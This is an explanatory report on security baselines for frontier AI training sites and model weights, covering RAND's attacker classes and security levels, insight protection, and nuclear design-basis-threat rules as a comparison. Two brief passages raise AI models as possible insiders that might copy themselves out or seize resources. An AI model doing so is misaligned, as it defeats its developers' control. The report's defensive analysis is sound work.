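# Setting security baselines for frontier AI training sites and model weights at the design stage

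## What is protected, from whom, and why design comes first

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Companies train such models on a training cluster, which links up to hundreds of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic) and has its own storage and networks. The data centre that houses the cluster can cost billions of dollars. Training produces a file containing the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's consent.

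A security baseline for a frontier AI training site specifies in advance which attackers the site must withstand. This set of attackers and their capabilities is called a threat baseline. In a design-stage review, reviewers check the plans against it while the location, layout and hardware can still change. Nuclear regulators and the agencies that approve secure government rooms have long worked this way. The practice is new for AI training sites. Most of what exists is voluntary, in draft or only proposed, and no country appears to require a full security review of a frontier training site before construction begins.

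### The weights

RAND, an American research institute, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored in very large matrices. To produce output, the computer passes its input through these matrices layer by layer, so the weights and a comparatively short program make up the whole model.

The size of the file follows from two numbers:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

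A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. The number of bytes per parameter depends on the number format. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that scientific computing usually uses four or eight bytes per number, while AI work has moved to two and increasingly to one. Less precise numbers speed up training and save memory and power. They also make the file smaller, so the same trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte at one byte each.

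Two terabytes of model weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, but nobody can memorise them, and sending them over a network gives defenders something to notice. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights uniquely defensible for this reason. Algorithmic secrets, the methods behind a model, are harder to protect because they can be a few lines of code or an idea in an employee's head. Size is still a weaker defence than the uncompressed figure suggests, because an attacker can compress the file before smuggling it out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines this danger.

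A model's weights always exist in more than one copy. During training, the current weights sit in the memory of the accelerators, which read and update them constantly. A trillion-parameter model does not fit on one chip, so software splits it across many. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly. Operators therefore regularly save checkpoints, snapshots from which an interrupted run can resume, and each full checkpoint contains the weights as they were at that moment. After training, the developer copies the finished weights to each group of servers that answers users' requests, and some of those servers may be in other buildings or belong to other companies. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group working on the highest level of protection, said that weights were sometimes kept on researchers' laptops, a practice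 she expected to become less common.

### The parts of a training site

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones, a scheme NIST first drew up for research supercomputers. The computing zone holds the accelerators and the fast links between them. The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models. Users and outside datasets enter through the access zone, as do customers' requests if the site also serves a model to the public, so it is also the usual way out. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, schedule jobs, control accounts and read the logs. An intruder with full control of the management zone can usually reach the other three.

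The computers sit in a building with a perimeter, a power supply and a cooling plant. Industrial control systems run the power and cooling, and have weaknesses of their own. Suppliers handle the equipment before the operator does, and staff handle it every day. NIST has left the building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work, but a designer has to consider them together with the computers, since an attacker can start from any of them.

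Security engineers distinguish three properties that an attack can damage. Confidentiality means that nobody reads data without permission, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and availability means that the system works when its owner needs it.

Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality. A thief can copy them from the accelerators' memory or, more conveniently, from storage, where the weights already exist as complete files. IAPS lists the main networks, the separate management networks that administrators use, and covert channels as ways to get the weights out. The building also matters because running chips give off electromagnetic and power signals from which a listener with the right equipment may infer secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS considers today's AI hardware probably poorly defended against this. Reading terabytes of weights from these signals would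 rarely be practical, but an encryption key is short and may be enough to decrypt the weights.

Tampering, which compromises integrity, begins earlier and lasts longer. An attacker can poison the training data, change the stored weights, or plant a backdoor in a component before it reaches the site. IAPS includes cables, cooling and power systems among the components at risk. Thiergart worries most about sabotage that makes a model underperform and wastes its developer's computing time without obvious signs that anything is wrong.

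An attacker can disrupt a site without access to the weights file. Power and cooling are the obvious targets, but the computing zone is also fragile. Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed node can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. Because machines in the hall break every day, a deliberate fault could also pass for an ordinary one for some time.

These aims can conflict. Keeping a spare set of checkpoints in a second building protects well against fire, but it also creates a second place from which the model can be stolen.

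### Who might attack

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, describes the likely thieves as anyone from amateur hackers to nation-states. IAPS focuses on the most capable of these, especially China and Russia. Chinese state-sponsored groups have gone undetected in critical American networks for months or years. Foreign intruders frequently breach even high-security government systems, so no building should be expected to keep out every attacker.

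Perimeter defences do little against threats that start inside the site. Employees are one such threat, and Thiergart cited a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents on chip design. She also wanted designers to treat the AI models themselves as possible insiders, since a capable model running there might try to copy itself out or take control of resources.

### Copying compared with removal

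Much of physical security developed to protect objects that a thief has to carry away. If someone steals a gold bar from a vault, the next inventory reveals the loss and the police have an object to look for. A thief can copy model weights and leave the owner's files in place, so an inventory finds nothing missing and the police have no missing object to look for. The theft may never be noticed unless someone detects the copying itself.

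The owner also cannot get the stolen copy back. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, hosting sites can later remove the file, but people who have already stored it can keep it and pass it on. The same is true of stolen weights. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and has none of the legal, commercial or reputational reasons for caution that a company has.

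Most of a designer's effort therefore goes into protecting the weights before a copy leaves the site. Guards who arrive ten minutes after a gold robbery may still stop the van, but once a file transfer has finished, there is nothing left to stop. Slowing the transfer gives defenders more time to interrupt it, and a cap on outbound bandwidth is one of the central ideas in the draft Security Level 5 standard for AI data centres.

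Because weights can be copied, they are also only as secure as the least secure place that holds them. A developer can build a training site with excellent security and then send the finished model to a dozen sites with ordinary security. A review of a single building will miss this unless the reviewers also check where the weights go next.

### The public record of theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft, though they knew of other intrusions at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. The lack of confirmed cases is only limited evidence that no weights have been stolen, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and most AI companies had no duty to report incidents when IAPS wrote its study. OpenAI, for example, did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because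 it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no link to a foreign government.

Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two breaches in autumn 2026. In the first, which it discovered on 6 October, intruders used internal company credentials to get into customer accounts. Fireworks later found that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted research and development machines for Fireworks. A day later, the intruders used the provider to reach those machines and run their own workload (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026).

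The business magazine Inc. Russia, citing Fireworks itself, reports that model weights were among the compromised data, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also lists weights. The accounts differ on which breach exposed the models, and none names a model from a frontier developer. A large part of Fireworks' business is running open-weight models, whose original weights are already public, so the sensitive files were presumably customers' own adapted versions. Model weights have probably now been stolen at least once, but it still seems true that no frontier developer has publicly confirmed the theft of its own.

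Reports of "stolen" models in 2026 often concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another without obtaining its weights. American security agencies warned in September that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI accused one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of using specially written prompts to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. It counted up to 16,000 such requests over two days in July but confirmed that Moonshot had not hacked its systems, as Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reported. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities through the same access that paying customers have, so shielded rooms and isolated networks do not prevent it.

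### Decisions that are hard to undo

Operators can add some protections at any time, such as stricter passwords, better monitoring or a second signature for access to the weights, but other choices become hard to change as the site is built.

- The location fixes which country's laws apply, who can get physically close, and how far the site is from hostile forces. IAPS expects limits on energy and permits to push many sites outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. Remoteness has a price too. Thiergart doubts that frontier engineers would move to the desert, so an isolated site is likely to need remote access, which is one more route for an intruder.
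- Shielding against stray signals goes into walls, doors and the points where cables enter. To add it later, the operator may have to empty a hall full of running machines.
- The network layout decides whether the machines that hold the weights sit behind one narrow exit or have dozens of connections to everything else. Once the cables are in and the software depends on them, closing those connections can break the daily work of the site.
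- Some chip features exist only in silicon. An operator cannot install hardware for encrypted processing, or for proving which software a device is running, as an update on a chip that lacks it. Chips do wear out and go out of date within years, though, so this decision comes round again sooner than the others.
- Suppliers leave their work inside the building. If a power unit arrives with a backdoor, finding it may mean taking apart equipment that the operator has already switched on and come to depend on.

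IAPS bases its case for early security on this difference. Drawing on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich argue that building in security features from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary. The timing matters because companies are building fast. In the United States, the operators' spending on physical assets rose by 40% from 2022 to 2024, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year to follow. IAPS does not believe these sites are on course to withstand advanced state attackers. It also doubts the market will correct this, because a company bears only part of the damage from a breach and the rest falls on competitors and national security.

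Bengio and colleagues write that coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. RAND similarly argued that if AI advances rapidly over the next few years, adequate security will need large investments that start now.

The general argument is persuasive for walls, location and cabling, but less so for everything else. Expert opinion is a reasonable guide to what engineers can retrofit and a rougher guide to what a retrofit costs. A site being designed today will hold models that nobody has trained yet, and its attackers will have tools that nobody has seen. That is a reason to build in a margin, and equally a reason to expect the first baseline to become outdated. The Fireworks intruders came in through credentials and a supplier's cloud, so better walls would not have kept them out, but an early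 decision about which outside machines may hold customers' models might have limited what they found.

### From attackers to requirements

Builders cannot work from a general goal such as protection from spies, so someone has to turn the threat baseline into separate requirements, which security engineers call controls. NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and organisations select the ones their systems need. An overlay adapts such a catalogue to one kind of system. NIST SP 800-234 is an overlay for high-performance computing, and Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on it for AI data centres.

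A catalogue lists the kinds of security measures a site might need, but how strong each measure has to be depends on who will try to defeat it. To judge this, most writers on AI security use RAND's classification, which sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and matches each class with a level of protection.

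## RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND (2024) introduced this classification in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. They sorted attackers into classes, listed the ways to steal weights, asked experts which attackers could carry out which attacks, and worked out a set of defences for each class. They interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats.

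The report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It leaves out poisoned training data, sabotage and outages, so an owner who uses RAND's levels as the threat baseline for a whole site has to add those threats.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities (OC) and defines each by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
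|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
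| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and more | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

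The figures are rough ceilings, and they take precedence over the labels. Each class also has all the capacities of the classes below it.

Each class describes a type of operation, so one intelligence agency can run operations in several classes. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but mount only a handful at OC5. To indicate the scale, it cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Whether a site must withstand China therefore depends partly on how much China would want that particular model.

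The budgets look small for the number of people involved. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely pay their salaries in many countries. The sum makes sense only as the extra cost of one operation to an organisation that already has the staff and tools. For the same reason, RAND warns against judging a site's security by the cost of breaking in. A state that has developed a way into a common web browser, for example, can use it on many targets.

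OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs. They attack in different ways, but RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment.

### Thirty-eight attacks and their scores

RAND lists 38 attack vectors (ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories. Four run unauthorised code on the target's machines, four exploit existing passwords and accounts, and four undermine the access control system. Three go around the main defences, for example by finding a less secure copy of the data. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Three reach isolated networks or pick up signals, and seven involve physical access, from planted devices to a military takeover. Three come through suppliers, and five come through people, such as by bribery or extortion.

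RAND usually listed an attack only if it had a documented success against a real system. It made exceptions for new attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

The experts judged how feasible each attack was for each class on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with only basic, widely available defences. If the attack targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the company had it. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when other steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

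The experts gave estimates, commented on draft scores and then discussed them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of opinion and says that it disregarded claims that known attacks contradicted. A few of RAND's scores show how the classes differ:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
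| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side channels, including emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Nine attacks score 1 for every class up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. (RAND counts eight in its text, but its table contains nine.) Five of them concern the building or the hardware inside it: the last three in the table above, a military takeover, and defeating the physical protection of a device. Two more work through people, by planting a job applicant or putting pressure on the organisation. So an owner who expects attacks from states rather than criminals faces an additional group of mostly physical threats.

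### From scores to security levels

Each security level (SL) has to withstand the attacker class of the same number. RAND's benchmark for each level is a list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum. A measure against an attack first appears at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that attack. For example, OC1 to OC3 score 1 for side channels and OC4 scores 2, so protection against the simplest attacks through emanations starts at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in consultation with the experts, because measures affect one another and a site needs further layers in case one fails.

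The definitions are worded more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

SL1 amounts to ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and regular software updates. SL2 requires the organisation to keep weights on servers and off laptops, guard its data centres and commission outside security reviews. It does not cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The next three levels build on these measures:

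| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where weights sit | Centrally managed storage on dedicated machines | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data leaves | A completely isolated network |
| Access to weights | A software interface that makes copying harder; approval by several people | Special hardware for all external interfaces; confidential computing when available | Strict limits on outside connections; hardware that disables most communication |
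| Stray signals | – | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest emanation attacks | Noise, time delays and other advanced measures |
| Building | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and devices | More guards and sensors; no personal devices near the weights | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections |
| Suppliers | Security on a par with the organisation's own | Code audits for the hardware in all devices | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
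| Staff and owners | An insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
| Independent security layers | Two | Four | Eight |

RAND does not sort these measures by when an owner must decide on them. Network isolation, protection against emanations, the choice of suppliers, and chips that support confidential computing belong in the original design, while approval rules, staff vetting and test attacks can wait. Extra guards can also be added later if the building has room for them and few enough doors to watch.

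On this reading, most of SL3 concerns how a site is operated, while SL4 and SL5 depend heavily on its design. RAND likewise notes that SL4 may change how data centres are set up, and that SL5 means rethinking how companies build them. It generally advises organisations to complete one level before paying for the next. But a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures of the higher levels straight away.

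In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the products then available and expected companies to need help from the national security community. Two proposals have since tried to show what SL5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that uses RAND's term, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for running trained models.

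### The 2026 controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, proposes 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The attackers considered are organised cybercriminals and insiders, as in OC3. RAND designed the controls for organisations to introduce step by step within six to twelve months.

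That comes to more than eight controls per attack, though one control can help against several. The 2024 scores would put 29 attacks above the threshold for OC3, so RAND has probably revised the list or the ratings since then. The government catalogue is a practical starting point because security assessors already know its controls. The 2024 benchmark for SL3 instead pointed to NIST SP 800-171, which sets requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information.

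Six to twelve months is too short to move a site and leaves little time to rebuild one. If the estimate is right, the owner of an existing site can add most of SL3 while the site stays in use. The measures in the 2024 benchmark fit this conclusion, because a company can keep its copies of the weights in fewer places, put a restrictive interface in front of them and start an insider threat programme without altering the building.

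The estimate is still a design goal, and it depends on where a company starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claimed that no company then met SL3, so the work may be substantial even if it needs no new building. Early decisions make some of that work easier. RAND wants the whole supply chain secured at SL3, including the air conditioners, and a buyer can write that into the purchase contract. Searching a hall for hidden devices is simpler when no other tenant has equipment there.

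A design-stage review of an SL3 site should therefore spend little time on the 262 controls and more on whether the site could later reach SL4. The owner may never need SL4, but the plans can leave room for shielding and route the data connections through a few exits.

### Ideas that people can memorise

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the methods behind a model. The paper estimates that for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen method in several generations of models, but needs chips, data and engineers to train them, whereas stolen weights provide a working model straight away.

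The researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and gathered the views of 20 experts, half of them remotely. They kept the five attacker classes and nine categories of attack but arrived at 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of employees in conversation, and learning it from former employees. The experts judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs, mainly because organisations make mistakes such as exposing passwords.

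Participants pointed out that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Limiting outbound bandwidth would not stop such a leak. A company also cannot confine its methods to a few servers, as SL2 requires for weights, because engineers need to discuss them, write them down and implement them in code.

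The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that each person has only the part they need. The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) make this progressively stricter:

- ISL1 adds a few measures to basic security, such as closer monitoring of important devices.
- ISL2 asks teams to share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- ISL3 sets up formal compartments with access lists, and restricts removable drives and personal devices.
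- ISL4 separates the compartments by encryption and adds soundproof rooms, shielding against radio signals and strict rules on foreign travel.
- ISL5 bars staff in the most sensitive compartments from working in any other. It also bans remote work and includes living quarters on site.

The insight levels supplement the weight levels, but a company can choose the two separately. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its methods at ISL2 if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

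The higher insight levels enlarge the area that a building designer must protect. Weights can stay in the computer hall, but researchers talk in offices and meeting rooms, which ordinary plans for a training site may not include. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify shielding, perimeter sensors and changes for visual and acoustic privacy as work to start early at ISL4. The isolated facilities for ISL5 can take years because they need specialised construction, accreditation and possibly coordination with the government.

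### How far to trust the ratings

RAND's scores are expert judgements. Nobody has measured how often these attacks succeed against AI companies, and there are few cases to measure. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

The experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed far more about state attackers and the highest levels, where mistakes in a building matter most. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A score midway between those positions may not match any expert's view.

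Answers about side channels, the main reason for shielding, varied especially widely. In the 2026 study of algorithmic insights, views on physical protection differed partly by professional background. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproof facilities were necessary or worth the cost, while most from intelligence considered them essential. The intelligence experts may have seen attacks that the others have not, or they may just be used to such buildings. Outsiders cannot tell which, because much of the evidence is secret.

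Limits on output rates also divided the experts. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they would do little to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate work. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

The scoring rule has a weakness too. RAND treats a score of 1 as infeasible, yet it covers any chance up to 20%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

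chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. The true chance is usually lower because attempts on the same site are not independent: a good lock stops everyone who lacks the skill to open it. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the risk, but its rule for placing measures uses the score for a single operation.

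The scores also describe a company with basic defences, so they show which attacks an owner should worry about, but not how much harder the SL4 measures make those attacks. The 2024 report relies on general consultation with experts to judge that difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked their experts to rate the defences as well as the attacks, then used the gaps between the two sets of ratings to correct levels that were too weak or too strong. These ratings are still opinions, but they do address how well the defences work against the attacks.

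RAND thinks its ratings may underestimate the threat. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and states probably have methods that no outside expert has thought of.

RAND expects to correct its benchmarks and does not offer them as a complete standard. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls them preliminary systems that "roughly achieve each level" on its page *Securing AI Model Weights*. A site could have every SL4 measure and still fall to an OC4 attack, or it could have a somewhat different set of measures and withstand one. The lists are most useful for spotting large gaps in a plan.

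### AI-assisted attackers

RAND defines its attacker classes by people, time and money, but AI changes how much a few people can do with a small budget. The 2024 report marked seven of the 38 attacks as likely to change quickly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks. In a later essay for IFP, an American think tank, members of the same team expected AI models to give attackers with few resources more and more power.

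The definitions can accommodate AI-assisted attackers better than the labels can. An operation belongs in OC3 if it is comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals over several months. An amateur whose AI tools achieve the same result is therefore running an OC3 operation, even on a budget of $1,000. The number of attackers in the higher classes could grow quickly, although what each class can do stays the same. A model that tries to copy itself out of the site is harder to classify, because the definitions refer only to human attackers.

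AI probably helps attackers more with finding unknown software flaws than with carrying a listening device past a guard. Finding such flaws scored 1 for amateurs and 4 for OC3 in 2024, and automation could close much of that gap. Physical protection designed around today's attacker classes may therefore stay adequate for longer than digital protection. A cautious designer could plan the network for attackers one class above the chosen baseline, though the sources don't measure how far AI has moved attackers up the scale.

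Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show employees information they are not allowed to see. Their ISL4 benchmark bans assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

### What RAND leaves to others

RAND's levels help an owner estimate what a given degree of protection requires, but RAND does not say which level any site should meet. Its 2024 report covers what AI companies can do themselves, not the role of governments, and mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. Protecting them will be much harder in a country whose own intelligence services use state power at home.

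One AI developer publicly aligns its security levels with RAND's goals and principles but not with the concrete benchmark measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's statement and criticises the phrase "generally aligned" as vague. The company's position is reasonable, given how tentatively RAND presents the benchmarks, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

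A permit or building contract that required only "SL4" would have the same problem. It would also need to name the measures that count as evidence and the people who will inspect them. Before that, someone has to choose the attacker class. A company that chooses alone has a reason to pick a less capable class, because others would bear much of the harm from a theft.

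## Nuclear plants: a threat fixed before licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, defines in a regulation the attackers that nuclear plants must prepare for. Owners do not choose these themselves, and applicants for comparable plants all work from the same text. The nuclear sector calls this official threat baseline a design basis threat. According to the NRC, it has been part of the regulations since 1979.

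### The attackers on the list

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* contains two design basis threats. One covers radiological sabotage, meaning an attack that could endanger the public by releasing radiation. The other covers theft of weapon-usable uranium or plutonium in significant amounts. The NRC generally applies the sabotage threat to power reactors and to the fuel plants that handle such material, and the theft threat to those fuel plants alone. The two lists of attackers are nearly identical:

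- a violent assault, a stealthy attack or a deception, by one group, several groups or separate individuals, through one entrance or many
- well-trained attackers, "willing to kill or be killed", who know which equipment to go for
- help from an insider, who may open doors and disable alarms or only pass on information
- automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents
- vehicles on land and water, to carry people and equipment
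- an internal threat
- a vehicle bomb on land or water, possibly timed to coincide with an assault
- a cyber attack

Designers need to know how many attackers and how large a bomb to plan for, but the NRC keeps those figures out of the public regulation. In response to public comments on the current version, the agency said that the assessments behind it contained classified and safeguards information (commissioners' vote record, NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements*). Safeguards information is unclassified, but the law restricts it because it could help an attacker.

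This split lets the public debate the kinds of attacker without revealing how much force would overwhelm a plant, but outsiders cannot check whether the secret figures are high enough. Secrecy also hinders design work. Companies may currently store safeguards information only on standalone computers, which the agency calls a significant burden for reactor designers who want to build security in from the start. The agency proposes letting them view the information over a protected network. A partly secret baseline for AI sites would create the same problem, since architects, chip suppliers and cooling contractors would all need to know some of it.

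The NRC can quickly change the threat that plants must defend against by issuing an order, then turn the order into a general rule later. In April 2003 it ordered existing plants to meet a revised threat. It proposed writing those requirements into the regulation in November 2005 and published the final rule in March 2007. During this period, Congress passed a 2005 law that listed twelve factors for the agency to consider. The general rule took almost four years, but the tougher orders applied to existing plants throughout. For AI, where attackers' tools can change within months, the power to issue orders may be more useful than rulemaking.

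### Enemy states left out

A much older regulation limits what the NRC can require under the design basis threat. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, which dates from 1967, exempts applicants from providing design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The exclusion also covers early site permits and standard reactor designs (NRC's *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts*). The NRC kept it in its new framework for advanced reactors, finalised in March 2026 (Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.110 Attacks and destructive acts*).

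The NRC does not read "or other person" as exempting plants from defending against terrorists, though the literal wording could. Its design basis threat describes attackers much like a terrorist squad. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed overhaul of the security rules, the agency says the design basis threat focuses on non-state actors.

Most writers on AI security want nearly the opposite focus. RAND's two most capable attacker classes are essentially state operations, and they are the main argument for spending heavily on securing a frontier training site. An AI rule that copied the nuclear division of labour would exclude the attackers it was meant to address.

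The exclusion makes more sense for military attack than for espionage. A power company can't run its own air defences, so it is reasonable to leave missiles to the armed forces. But a foreign state's agents may get in by bribing a technician, and only the site's operator can decide how much that technician can reach. An AI baseline could leave military attack to governments and still require the owner to defend against foreign intelligence services. The nuclear rules contain no wording for such a requirement, and they provide little experience of asking a private company to withstand an intelligence service.

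### What an applicant files

A company can apply to build and operate a power reactor by two main routes. On the older route, it gets a construction permit first and submits its full security plans later, when it applies for an operating licence. On the other, it applies for a combined licence that covers both construction and operation, so the NRC receives the plans before building begins. The threat is always fixed before licensing, but the NRC does not always review the full plans before construction. The NRC writes that the initial designs of the existing reactors did not account for security.

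The security submission consists of four plans:

- The physical security plan sets out barriers, sensors, searches, access controls and guards.
- The training and qualification plan covers the people who will carry out that work.
- The safeguards contingency plan describes how they will respond to an attack.
- The cybersecurity plan covers the plant's digital systems.

NRC staff judge whether the physical security plan lets the plant detect, assess, interdict and neutralise attackers up to the design basis threat. Interdicting attackers means getting armed responders between them and their target, and neutralising them means defeating them. The analysis centres on target sets, which are combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to disable to cause a dangerous release. If a plant has three pumps and needs only one, attackers have to destroy all three, so guards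 can prevent the release by holding one pump room.

The standard of proof is "high assurance". The commissioners decided in 2016 that this meant the same as the "reasonable assurance" used for safety, and warned against a "zero risk" mentality. The existing rules also set fixed requirements, such as a minimum of ten armed responders.

The cyber rule, 10 CFR 73.54, leaves more to the operator. It requires operators to protect computers and networks tied to safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyber attacks up to the design basis threat. Operators usually start from the standard set of measures in one of two approved guides, the NRC's RG 5.71 or the industry's NEI 08-09. All operating plants have carried out their cybersecurity plans. None has ever used the special procedure for reporting a cyber incident; operators have used the NRC's general safety and security channels instead.

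The agency's panel of outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, does not review threat assessment, physical security or mock attacks, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Opponents of a new reactor can contest its licence in a hearing, which for the most complex applications usually has to fit an 18-month schedule under a rule published in November 2026 (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

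### Mock attacks after the plant opens

Since 1991, the NRC has tested plant security with force-on-force exercises, because a written plan can't show whether guards will reach the right door in time. In each exercise, a mock adversary with capabilities drawn from the design basis threat attacks a working plant. The NRC tested each plant once every eight years at first, and once every three years after the attacks of September 2001.

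*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the commissioners approved a large change to this programme in April 2026. By 2028 the plants will run the exercises themselves while NRC staff observe. The agency will still pick the target, but the owner will help plan the attack. The NRC will stop rating exercises "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate", because officials think a verdict makes both sides concentrate on winning. Routine security inspections will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

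Officials have a point that owners know their buildings better than inspectors do. But an owner who helps write the test can steer it away from a known weakness, perhaps without meaning to. Without a verdict, outsiders will also find it harder to tell whether a plant's defenses would have held.

### The proposed rules of 2026

The proposed overhaul, published on 26 June 2026, follows a presidential order of May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactors. Plants would still have to protect against the design basis threat, but would have more freedom in how they do so. The NRC would drop the ten-responder minimum and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. Each guard would join a full exercise every three years instead of every year. With the NRC's approval, an owner could rely entirely on the police or other outside responders. The revised cyber guide would have about 19% fewer controls.

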